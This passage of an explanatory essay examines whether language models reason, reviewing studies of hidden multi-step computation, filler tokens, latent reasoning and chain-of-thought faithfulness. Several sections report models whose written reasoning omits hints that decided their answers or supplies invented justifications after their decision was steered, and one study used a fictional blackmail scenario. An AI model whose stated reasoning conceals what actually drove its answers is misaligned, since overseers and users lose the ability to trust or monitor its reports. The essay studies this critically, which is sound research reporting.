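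Greenblatt's comparison of sums and look-ups shows how much the sequence matters. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 correctly added two recalled numbers, such as uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death (92 + 76 = 168), 85.7% of the time. It correctly named the element whose atomic number equals such a sum only 7.3% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's best scores on these two tasks were 89.0% and 36.0%. A network can recall both numbers at the same time, but it can't look up the element until it has the sum. The mix of facts differed slightly between the tasks, though probably not enough to explain such a drop.

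When Greenblatt put all the necessary facts in the prompt as tables and repeated the prompt, Opus 4.5 answered all the two- and three-step questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-step ones. So recalling facts from memory accounts for a good part of the difficulty.

Hagendorff and Fabi (2025), in *Beyond Chains of Thought*, tested hidden steps on a wider range of problems. A prompt might tell the model to answer an unrelated question in German if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and in English if it is smaller. The model has to solve the problem before it writes its first word. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did best of the 18 models, getting about 75% of 4,000 items right. The right language was never English, so a model could have scored well by switching whenever the prompt mentioned another language. But the models averaged 86.5% on a sample of items reversed so that English was right. This makes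 that trick an unlikely explanation, though the researchers could not rule out other shortcuts.

Models can do a growing amount of work without written steps. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a study from Redwood Research, compares models by how long people take to answer the questions that a model gets right half the time without written steps. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5 this was about three minutes, and the figure for frontier models has doubled roughly every year since 2019. On software tasks where models may write out their reasoning, the equivalent figure doubled about twice as fast. The study attributes the difference to written reasoning, which accounts for most of the improvement since GPT-4. OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra can do much more sequential work without written steps than GPT-5.6 Sol.

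### Game boards and future moves

Board games allow a cleaner test because researchers know exactly what the correct intermediate results would be. In a 2023 study that Millière and Buckner describe, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from the game Othello, without ever showing it a board. Probes could still read the positions of the pieces from the network's activity. When researchers altered that activity so that one square appeared to hold a piece of the other colour, the network's predicted moves changed to ones that would be legal on the altered board.

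Many people took this as evidence that the network had built a model of the game. Later studies complicated this view by suggesting that the network has no single method for keeping track of the board. It relies on what researchers have called a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that sometimes conflict but together usually give the right result.

The later work changed the explanation of how the network arrives at the board position, but the interventions still show that it uses the position to choose moves. That is enough for premise 2, because an intermediate conclusion can come from a messy collection of rules. But the network may be unreliable on positions that none of its local rules fits.

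The Othello network only had to make legal moves, and Millière and Buckner know of no evidence that it simulates future moves. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues looked for this kind of lookahead in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. The program normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, but they studied a single pass of the network without the search. On a selected set of puzzles, a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Disturbing the network's activity on the square where that later move would land was unusually damaging to its choice of immediate move.

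This is evidence that something like a search could take place inside a forward pass, a possibility Millidge's commenter raised. The network's activity pointed to a good continuation a few moves long, but the experiments did not show the network comparing many alternatives the way the full program does.

### Extra tokens with nothing in them

A language model can also do more computation without writing out any steps. Filler tokens are meaningless text, such as a row of dots, placed between a question and its answer. The network processes every token it reads, so filler adds positions where it can compute.

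Early attempts, such as the row of dots, failed. In 2024, Jacob Pfau and colleagues trained small transformers that did benefit from such filler. One of their tasks was to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. According to Balesni and colleagues, the ability was hard to teach and needed a particular mixture of training examples with and without written steps.

Recent commercial models benefit from filler tokens without any such training by the experimenter. In Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Opus 4.5 had to answer each of 907 fairly easy competition mathematics problems immediately, and got 45% right. When Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each problem, it got 51% right. It got 50% with dots, and 51% with either placeholder Latin or the problem repeated five times. Counting to 3,000 didn't help further, giving 50%. With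 up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, the same model solved 90.6%.

Filler lets a network do more operations in parallel, but not more in sequence. Suppose a network has 60 layers. Each of the 300 extra positions goes through the same 60 layers, and each layer can only use results from the layers below it, so the longest chain of dependent operations between question and answer is still 60 layers long. Filler can't lengthen that chain the way a written step does, because its text is fixed in advance and contains no result.

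Pfau's task shows why width can still be useful. A list of 12 numbers has 66 pairs, and each pair can be checked independently for a third number that brings the total to zero. With enough filler, a network could check all the pairs at once, each at a separate position, and then combine the results.

Filler also raised Gemini 3 Pro's scores on Greenblatt's questions about recalled facts, from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step ones. This is more surprising, because each look-up depends on the one before. The network has enough layers for three look-ups, so depth may not have been the limit. The extra positions might let it retrieve a fact more reliably, or look up the next fact for several candidates before it has selected one. Nobody has yet established which of these happens.

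### How far ahead the activity points

A model could in principle work out its answer before it starts writing a chain of thought. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested this on 12 kinds of task. They recorded a model's activity while it wrote out its reasoning and trained probes on this activity to predict the tokens that would follow, the length of the reasoning and the final answer.

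In one task, the model had to determine whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times in a sequence, and it counted the digits one by one in its written reasoning. The probe's predictions of the answer were close to chance until the last count, then more than 90% accurate. In another task, the model had to determine whether a path connected two points, and the probe could read the answer only after the model had written out a complete path or loop.

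On easier questions the probes found an earlier signal, but Xu and colleagues describe it as a rough sense of the answer. The signal was less accurate than the answers the model gave when it had to reply at once. They also used the signal to decide when a model could skip its written reasoning, which it could do on 16.2% of a set of common-sense questions and 12.4% of the exam questions in MMLU, with little loss of accuracy overall. The probes were generally poor at predicting tokens further ahead or the total length of the reasoning.

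A probe can miss information that is present in a form it wasn't built to detect. But on the counting task, the models also did little better than chance when they had to answer without written steps, so the probe is unlikely to have missed an answer they had computed. The circuits described earlier can solve this problem in four levels, which suggests that the models' failure probably reflects what they had learned as well as their depth.

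Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan further ahead when it writes rhyming couplets. Lindsey and colleagues often found features for a possible last word of the second line, such as "rabbit", at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. They inserted a different word's features at that point in 25 poems, and in 70% of cases the model wrote a line that ended with the new word. Choosing a rhyme early takes only a few associations, but the result of a long count isn't available until something has done the counting. So a network can plan ahead without having worked through the steps in between.

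### Loops and latent reasoning

Engineers can give a network more serial depth without making it write out intermediate steps. In latent reasoning, those steps stay in the network's internal activity. One way to do this is to loop the layers, feeding the top layer's output back into the bottom layer. A block of four layers that runs ten times has a serial depth of 40 layers but only four layers' worth of parameters.

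Zhang and colleagues fixed the failure they had found by adding a loop: they made the top four layers of their network share all their parameters with the bottom four, so that the same layers ran twice. The network could then look up the same facts in the second round as in the first. It learned to answer all four types of two-step question, including those whose second fact had appeared in training only on its own.

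Another method feeds a model's final internal activity back in as the next input, instead of choosing a token and reading that back. *A Taxonomy of Latent Reasoning* gives the example of Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Hao and colleagues developed. They argue that this lets the model keep several possible lines of reasoning open at once, where a written token would commit it to one.

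Coconut, which replaces written reasoning steps with latent ones, had mixed results with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. On a logic task that requires finding a path through a set of statements, it scored 97.0%, compared with 77.5% for a written chain of thought. On the school word problems of GSM8K, it scored 34.1%, below the written chain's 42.9% but far above the model that answered directly. Latent steps can therefore replace written ones for some problems, but in this experiment they were worse at exact arithmetic.

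*Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?* (Ge and Liao, 2026) reviews several other systems from 2025. One is Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, a network of only 7 million parameters that keeps a draft answer and repeatedly revises it. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles, higher than DeepSeek's R1 and several other large language models of the time. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained it specifically for such puzzles, and it can't do anything else. Still, it shows that a system can revise intermediate results over many steps without producing text.

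### What is left of the premise

Taken literally, premise 2 is false of at least some language models that answer at once, because "Texas" is an intermediate conclusion that later layers use. The premise's claim about revision is closer to true. A later layer can overwrite what an earlier one produced, but the earlier layer can't run again on the corrected version within the same pass. The hidden chains in these experiments were also short, and they often failed on facts that the model could easily state. The experiments don't settle the question for image classifiers or film recommenders, because researchers would have to probe each system separately.

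Whether a short hidden chain counts as reasoning depends on what premise 3 requires. If reasoning only requires an intermediate conclusion that leads to the answer, the model reasoned when it reached Austin. The chain also fits Locke's definition fairly well, because Texas is the idea that connects Dallas with Austin.

Hinton's criterion gives the opposite result because each layer in an ordinary forward pass has one fixed job, whatever partial results it passes on. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that this limits the model in practice, since it can't use a fact for the second step if only the lower layers have learned it. In the looped version, the same layers do both steps, which is close to what Hinton meant by rational inference.

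"A fast conclusion with parts" is therefore the better description of a model's answer in one ordinary pass. It allows for the hidden steps that researchers have found and explains why the model can't simply add more when a problem needs them.

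## Whether the written steps produce the answer

A language model that writes "391 = 17 × 23" and then answers "not prime" looks like an explicit reasoner, but its answer may not depend on what it wrote. To find out what written steps do, researchers have to separate three questions:

1. Does writing before answering make the answers better?
2. Do the particular steps cause the answer, so that different steps would have led to a different one?
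3. Does the text describe the work inside the network?

The answer to any one of these questions can be yes while the answers to the others are no. The table shows this with three invented models asked whether 391 is prime.

| Model | What happens | Does writing help? | Do the steps cause the answer? | Does the text describe the internal work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | It is right more often after writing anything at all, even the alphabet | Yes | No | No |
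| B | It would have said "not prime" at once. Instead it guesses that dividing by 17 leaves 2, writes this as if it had done the division, and answers "prime" | No | Yes | No |
| C | In its first pass the network finds that 391 is 20² − 3². It writes this down, but would have given the same answer without it | No | No | Yes |

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI reasoning at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that writing out steps improves results, that the text isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model, and that much of it can be removed without harm. Benchmark scores leave little doubt that writing out steps helps in mathematics, but the contribution of individual steps is much harder to establish.

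### Working that belongs to another maze

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested whether the steps have to be relevant. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes of 30 by 30 cells. A program can check every step of the working on such a problem, which is nearly impossible when the working is pages of ordinary English.

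The working came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells it has reached but not yet explored, and always explores next the one with the smallest value of

*f* = *g* + *h*

Here *g* is the number of moves from the start, and *h* is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. If the goal is at (2, 5), the cell at (1, 3) has *h* = 1 + 2 = 3. Valmeekam and colleagues turned each search into text and trained some models to write that text before the path. They trained others on the same mazes and correct paths, but paired each maze with the record of a search through a different maze. They trained one more model to give only the path.

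The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test mazes that each model solved. The loop-free mazes have a single route between any two points, the random-wall mazes can have several, and the caves have open chambers and looping corridors.

| Trained on | Tested on | No working | Correct working | Swapped working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free mazes | Loop-free mazes | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Loop-free mazes | Caves | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
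| Random-wall mazes | Random-wall mazes | – | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| Random-wall mazes | Caves | – | 62.1 | 95.4 |

Writing out steps made a very large difference, even when the steps were about the wrong maze. Nobody has fully explained why. The extra tokens give the network more positions in which to compute, as filler tokens do. Valmeekam and colleagues also suspect that training benefits from a consistent pattern, whether or not the pattern means anything.

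These models resemble the invented model A, but relevant working may still be useful to a model that learned from it. A model trained on swapped working learns never to rely on what it has written. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on data in which only some of the mazes had the wrong working. Accuracy fell at first as the share of swapped working rose, then recovered as it approached 100%. If models always ignored the content of the working, a small share of wrong working should not have lowered accuracy. The dip suggests that models trained on mostly correct working do use it, and are less accurate when it is sometimes misleading.

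A right answer can also follow faulty working. The model trained on correct working produced valid working for 97.7% of the loop-free mazes it solved. In a separate test, it solved 16.2% of mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, and only about half of those solutions had valid working. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct paths, raised the random-wall model's score from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its solutions with valid working fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On loop-free mazes, however, validity stayed at about 98%. The checker rejects a record of thousands of tokens for a single wrong operation, though a mistake in a dead end needn't affect the path.

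Models can also write correct working and then give a wrong answer. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati fine-tuned small language models to answer questions with correct working. One model with a billion parameters wrote correct working but a wrong answer on up to 5.5% of one dataset, 51.8% of another and 94.8% of a third. So the link between working and answer can range from close to almost absent, depending on the kind of question.

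Larger models can also learn from bad examples. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, found that fine-tuning a model on long chains of thought with wrong content worked nearly as well as fine-tuning it on correct ones, but that the structure of the chains was critical. A model that can already do the mathematics may learn from such examples to check its work and backtrack, and supply the right content itself. This would explain the result even if the content of the model's own steps does affect its answers.

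Mazes may also be unusually easy to solve without relevant written steps. In a loop-free maze, a cell is on the route exactly when blocking it would cut the start off from the goal, so a network could in principle test all the cells at once. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that irrelevant text can't be enough for every problem. If a model's chain of thought is replaced with text from a procedure of limited depth that never reads the original, producing the replacement and the answer takes only a fixed number of passes in total. The model then can't do better than the best system of that depth. On a task that is as sequential as possible, its accuracy therefore depends entirely on what the chain contains.

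### Deleting and changing single steps

A researcher can also test a model without further training, by changing one step in its own chain of thought and seeing whether the answer changes. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models this way, ranging from 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, mostly on mathematics problems.

They altered a step by slightly changing its numbers, stopped the model there, and added "The final result is" to make it answer. They then measured how far the change had moved the model's confidence in its original final answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier steps altered as well:

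*N* = confidence with the step intact − confidence with the step altered, earlier steps intact

*S* = the same difference, earlier steps altered

score = (|*N*| + |*S*|) / 2

The two versions measure different kinds of influence. Suppose a step repeats something the model has already worked out. If the earlier steps are intact, altering this step might lower the model's confidence only from 95% to 94%, so *N* is 0.01. If the earlier steps are altered, it might be the model's only sound clue and raise the confidence from 10% to 30%, so *S* is 0.20. The score is then 0.105.

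Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, the set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps that Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B wrote were decorative, compared with about 35% for Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super-120B. In a smaller model's answers to harder competition problems, a few steps mattered a great deal, with 6.4% scoring above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7. Some decorative steps were checks. A model could write a correct check of an earlier line and then give the answer that the check had shown to be wrong.

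Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps left Nemotron's accuracy largely unchanged, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Training a smaller Nemotron model on such shortened chains cut its average response on MATH from 732 tokens to 488, with no loss of accuracy. This is a reduction of about a third, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as 66%.

Even so, "decorative" may be too strong a word for a low-scoring step. A low score means that the step has little direct effect on the answer at that point, but it can still matter through the steps it leads to. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 23 in three lines: 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 3 = 51, then 340 + 51 = 391. If it has to answer right after the first line, it may be no closer to 391 than if that line had contained a slightly different number, so the line scores low. Once the third line exists, deleting the first two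 doesn't change the answer, but the model may have needed both to write the third. Zhao and colleagues call the method approximate and say that it may miss some causal routes.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tried to capture those indirect effects in *Thought Anchors*. They had the model continue from the start of each sentence 100 times, so that it could write a different sentence there and reach a new answer. They then compared the answers it reached after the original sentence with those it reached after a sentence that meant something different. A sentence's importance is the distance between the distributions of these two sets of answers.

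When Bogdan and colleagues cut the model off and forced an answer, as Zhao and colleagues did, calculations appeared to matter most. When they let it continue, sentences that chose a plan or went back on an earlier idea mattered most. This is probably because a plan largely determines which calculations follow, so a model that skips one will usually do it a few lines later. In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counted four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits, so a solver who kept to the first plan would be wrong even with perfect arithmetic.

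This study covered 20 responses from one 14-billion-parameter model. Bogdan and colleagues chose ten problems that the model got right between 25% and 75% of the time, so its steps were more likely than usual to affect the answer.

Artificial changes can also hide the influence of a step. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns into chains of thought about whether to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario. Handwritten sentences had no effect on the next few lines 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for sentences the model had produced at that point in another run. The handwritten sentences also changed the final decision much less. A model may ignore a line that doesn't fit, so changing numbers at random could make steps look less important than they are.

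The effect of steps also varies with the task. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that, for Nvidia's Nemotron-Ultra, removing a step mattered 6% of the time on judging the sentiment of a text, 67% on science questions and 89% on mathematics. The low figure for sentiment isn't surprising, since a model hardly needs a chain of thought to see that a reviewer disliked a film.

### Answers that form before the working ends

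If a model has settled on its answer after two lines, the next fifty lines can't have produced it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. At many points in each chain of thought, they used a probe to predict the final answer from the network's activity, and they also made the model answer immediately. They had another language model judge from the text so far whether the chain had reached an answer.

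On MMLU, whose exam questions mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, long before a conclusion appeared in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, accuracy started much lower and rose along with the text. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference in how fast the internal and written answers improved, with 0 meaning that they improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227. Stopping as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy.

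So the same model can need its written steps for one question but not for another. Larger models also had the answer earlier on MMLU, presumably because they know more. That makes a large model's chain of thought on an easy question especially poor evidence of how it reached its answer.

Probes can mislead here because, just before a model writes the name of a possible answer, its activity has to contain that name, whether or not the model will choose that answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) studied moments when a small model was about to mention a wrong option. A probe could identify the option the model was about to write 96.6% of the time, but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. In a different set-up, with another model on MMLU questions, the final answer was much easier to read than the option about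 to be mentioned. The small model's result therefore doesn't overturn the MMLU result, which the forced answers also support.

Decisions about what to do can also come early. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether a reasoning model would call an outside tool. A simple probe could often predict the decision with high confidence before the model began to write, in some cases before the first reasoning token. When the researchers pushed the model's internal activity towards the opposite decision, its behaviour changed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The chain of thought then often contained reasons for the new decision rather than objections to it.

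### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately reflects what led to the answer. To test this, they usually ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version in 2025, using six kinds of hint on questions from MMLU and GPQA. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the omission wasn't due to brevity.

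Young repeated the test with 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Acknowledgment rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relation to size. The models acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, a Stanford professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, and a claim about their own earlier answer 35.5% of the time.

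These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's version, almost twice its score in Anthropic's, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit and the judging more lenient. Classifying Young's data a second way gave 82.6% overall instead of 69.7%. Young also ran each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have changed for reasons other than the hint.

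*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), by Chua and Evans, found that reasoning models mention planted hints significantly more often than other language models do. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), by Arcuschin and colleagues, reports that chains of thought can also be unfaithful on ordinary questions that contain no planted hints.

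A chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint the model used is incomplete, but its steps may still affect the answer. To test this, Macar and colleagues took 40 MMLU questions on which a professor's hint swayed a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the first part of that chain, and let it finish 100 times. The more of the chain they gave it, the more often it reached the hinted answer.

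The hint had therefore affected the answer through the steps. It had nudged the model to recall one fact rather than another, or to continue where it might have reconsidered. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. Each nudge was small enough that the model without the hint didn't immediately correct it. This is close to the invented model B, whose steps cause its answer but don't describe where the answer came from.

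*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes the related objection that hint tests count incomplete accounts as unfaithful. Any short text must omit most of what a network computes. In some models, over half of the chains that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Allowing more tokens also raised the rate at which models mentioned hints, to as much as 90% in some settings. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* that a chain of thought is more like a scratchpad for work that needs memory or planning than a story about the model's reasoning. A person may need a scratchpad to do a calculation without writing down why they chose to do it.

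### The case against calling it thinking

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues drew a more radical conclusion in a position paper for ICML 2026, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* They argue that calling the written steps "thinking" is wishful, has little evidence behind it, creates false confidence and may send researchers in fruitless directions.

The length of a chain of thought, which developers often treat as a sign of effort, did not consistently match the difficulty of the problem. On mazes like those in its training set, one model wrote more when the search was harder, with a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. On a different kind of maze, the correlation was 0.02. Given an open grid with almost no obstacles, the model often wrote until it reached its length limit and still failed. The same researchers also found that people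 who couldn't check an answer themselves were more likely to accept a wrong one if they saw a chain of thought or a summary of it than if they saw the answer alone.

Their own suggestion, which they call speculative, is that the text works as an addition to the prompt. For a task *T*, there may be some extra text *A* such that

P(the model solves *T*, given *T* and *A*) > P(the model solves *T*, given *T* alone)

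Training would then teach the model to produce a suitable *A*, which needn't make sense to anyone. This fits the swapped mazes well. But the inequality means only that writing helps. It would also hold if *A* were a correct derivation and the model followed every line of it, so we can't use it to tell which is happening.

Kambhampati and colleagues are also sceptical of the "aha" that DeepSeek-R1 wrote mid-solution. They argue that a person says "aha" after a sudden change of mind, but a model has no such internal state, and its next pass differs from the last only by one more token. Boppana and colleagues found evidence against this. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probe also found large shifts in the model's leading answer. But the two didn't reliably occur at the same step, so a single "aha" is weak evidence that something in the model has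 just changed.

The position paper concedes that the text can be meaningful but denies that it has to be, and it recommends checking solutions directly instead of trusting the working. Its claim concerns what the text means to a human reader, and it explicitly exempts research into how the tokens help the model. Most of the experiments on steps are compatible with this claim. The stronger suggestion, that any match between text and computation may be a coincidence of the training data, is harder to reconcile with the studies in which changing a sentence changed the answer in the direction its meaning would suggest.

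Critics object that much of the evidence comes from small or old models. This is a fair objection to the maze experiments, whose models had about 380 million parameters, although the group reports largely similar results after fine-tuning an existing model with 8 billion. It is a weaker objection to Zhao and colleagues, who found many low-scoring steps in Kimi-K2.6, which has over a trillion parameters. A better objection to their result is that the problems were too easy. Kimi-K2.6 may not need most of its steps on MATH, just as DeepSeek-R1 doesn't need them on MMLU, and neither result shows what happens on a problem that the model couldn't solve without them.

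Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI goes much further. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, and Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that people could read how it did so. "The whole point is that the model is reasoning like a human would," he said. He also dismissed some earlier criticism, including Apple's puzzle experiments, as a result of flaws in obsolete models.

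A long original proof is the kind of task on which the steps are most likely to matter, so Bubeck is probably right that the model needed them. His claim that it reasons like a person needs more evidence. OpenAI released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Readers can use it to check the mathematics, but they can't delete a line of the original chain of thought and see whether the model still produces the proof. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep their models' raw chains of thought private, which is why most of these experiments use models with public weights.

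### Reasons that people make up afterwards

People's accounts of their own reasons are often unreliable too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers tended to pick the one furthest to the right. Nobody gave position as a reason for their choice, and almost everyone denied that it could have affected them.

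Language models do something similar. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, the method taught in school. They had found that it used two parallel calculations instead. Chains of thought that justify a decision after researchers have reversed it also closely resemble the shoppers' explanations.

People often reason well without describing their own mental processes accurately, so it would be unfair to require an accurate description from a model before counting it as reasoning. But on Boghossian's account, a thinker must draw a conclusion because she takes her premises to support it. By that standard, a shopper who cites the quality of the stockings didn't infer her choice from their quality. Likewise, a model that cites the facts of a question when a hint decided its answer didn't infer the answer from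 those facts.

Kambhampati and colleagues cite Nisbett and Wilson for a different reason, to distinguish explanations given afterwards from the text a model writes before its answer. A chain of thought is more like a person's work on paper. Someone who multiplies 23 by 17 on paper and writes 171 instead of 161 for 23 × 7 will probably end up with 401 instead of 391. She may not know how her brain produced that number, and the page doesn't record it, but her answer depends on what she wrote. A model's answer can depend on its chain of thought in the same way, and on hard problems it often seems to. On easy problems it often doesn't, and the text alone doesn't show whether it does.

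## General procedures or retrieval of familiar patterns

Even when a model's written steps produce its answer, those steps might come from memory. Someone who multiplies 23 by 17 on paper recalls 7 × 3 from a times table, but her method for combining the small results works for any two numbers. A language model might have a general method like this, or it might write steps that resemble worked solutions to similar problems in its training text. The second approach would succeed on familiar problems and fail on others.

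This is Shea's distinction between general and content-specific computation. To test which kind a system uses, researchers change a detail of a problem that shouldn't matter and see whether the answer changes. For example, a system that uses a general procedure should solve a sum about Ann's apples just as well when it is about Omar's stamps.

### Measuring the effect of irrelevant changes

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, proposes two measures. Let P(*y* | *x*) be the probability that a model gives to the continuation *y* after the text *x*, and let *t* be a change that preserves the logic of the text. The model is approximately invariant if

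distance between P(· | *x*) and P(· | *t*(*x*)) ≤ *ε*, for every such *t*

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if no outcome has a nonzero probability in both.

The other measure concerns a rule of logic, such as modus ponens. Whenever the rule leads from *x* to *y*, the model should satisfy

P(*y* | *x*) ≥ 1 − *δ*

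Suppose a model gives these invented probabilities for three questions that all follow from modus ponens:

| Question | Yes | No | Distance from the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| If it rains, the street gets wet. It is raining. Does the street get wet? | 96% | 4% | 0 |
| If a dax is red, it is heavy. This dax is red. Is it heavy? | 81% | 19% | 0.15 |
| If it rains, the street gets dry. It is raining. Does the street get dry? | 40% | 60% | 0.56 |

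Both numbers are worst-case values, so *ε* is at least 0.56 and *δ* at least 0.60. A model that applied the rule regardless of subject would have values near 0. This model's answers seem to depend on what it has learned about rain, much as Kim and colleagues found for syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions.

A model that answered "yes" to everything would get a perfect score on these measures, so a fair test also needs questions where "yes" is wrong, such as whether it must be raining if the street is wet. Højer proposed the measures without applying them to a model, and thinks that good scores would show only that a model's outputs are stable.

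Some models perform well on disguised problems. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro maintained its high performance on block-stacking puzzles when they were obfuscated. The paper takes this as evidence of real reasoning about the structure of the problem. It also cites summaries of the model's chain of thought, which are weaker evidence because they may not describe how the model got its answer.

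A high score on a test without such changes is weaker evidence that a model follows a general procedure. Quanta Magazine describes a Santa Fe Institute study in which Melanie Mitchell and colleagues found that reasoning models could do very well on analogy-like visual puzzles by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'". Suppose a puzzle's intended rule is "keep the innermost shape" and the innermost shape in every example happens to be blue. A model that follows the rule "keep the blue shape" gets full marks as long as the colours stay the same.

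### Arguments from how the models work

Højer also argues on theoretical grounds that when a language model's text looks like reasoning, it reflects statistical regularities in the training data, not a logical mechanism. The argument rests on describing the model as a Markov process, in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next state. The description fits because a language model can take in only a limited number of tokens, and those tokens determine the probabilities of the next one.

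But every computer with finite memory is also a Markov process, including one running a theorem prover. After the division program tries dividing 391 by 13, the contents of its memory determine that it will try 14 next, with probability 1. If being a Markov process ruled out reasoning, no computer could reason, whatever program it ran.

The description also leaves out how the model arrives at its probabilities. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. No network could store a separate entry for each, so the model has to compute the probabilities, and the dispute is about how it does this.

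Højer's argument about training is better. Training a model to predict text doesn't force it to be logically consistent, so any consistency depends on the data. This explains why nobody can guarantee that a model will apply modus ponens every time. But models can still learn general procedures, and the network that Wu and colleagues trained to trace variables did learn one. Reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers whether or not they are the most likely text.

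In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about abduction, which is reasoning from an effect to a probable cause. For example, someone who comes home to a wet lawn might conclude that it rained. In inference to the best explanation, a reasoner compares several such hypotheses and accepts the one that best accounts for the evidence. Floridi and colleagues think language models only appear to do this, because their training text is full of people's explanations. They point out that a model trained only on astrology would give astrologically plausible answers.

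A person who had read only astrology would probably do the same, and might reason well from bad premises. Floridi and colleagues also object that models propose explanations without checking them against reality. But a detective can compare explanations using only the facts in a file, so whether a model is reasoning depends on whether it makes that kind of comparison.

One can test this by changing something that should matter. Some philosophers treat inference to the best explanation as an informal version of Bayes' theorem:

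P(hypothesis | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis)

Suppose it rains on 20% of nights and the sprinkler runs on 10%, and that either would almost certainly leave the lawn wet. If the lawn is wet, rain is about twice as probable a cause as the sprinkler. But if the street outside is dry, as it would be after perhaps 2% of rainy nights, the sprinkler becomes about 25 times as probable as rain (0.10 against 0.20 × 0.02, or 0.004). A model that had only learned to follow "wet lawn" with "rain" would still answer "rain". A model that changed its answer in many unfamiliar cases like this would be doing at least part of what Floridi and colleagues say models don't do.

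### Puzzles that grow

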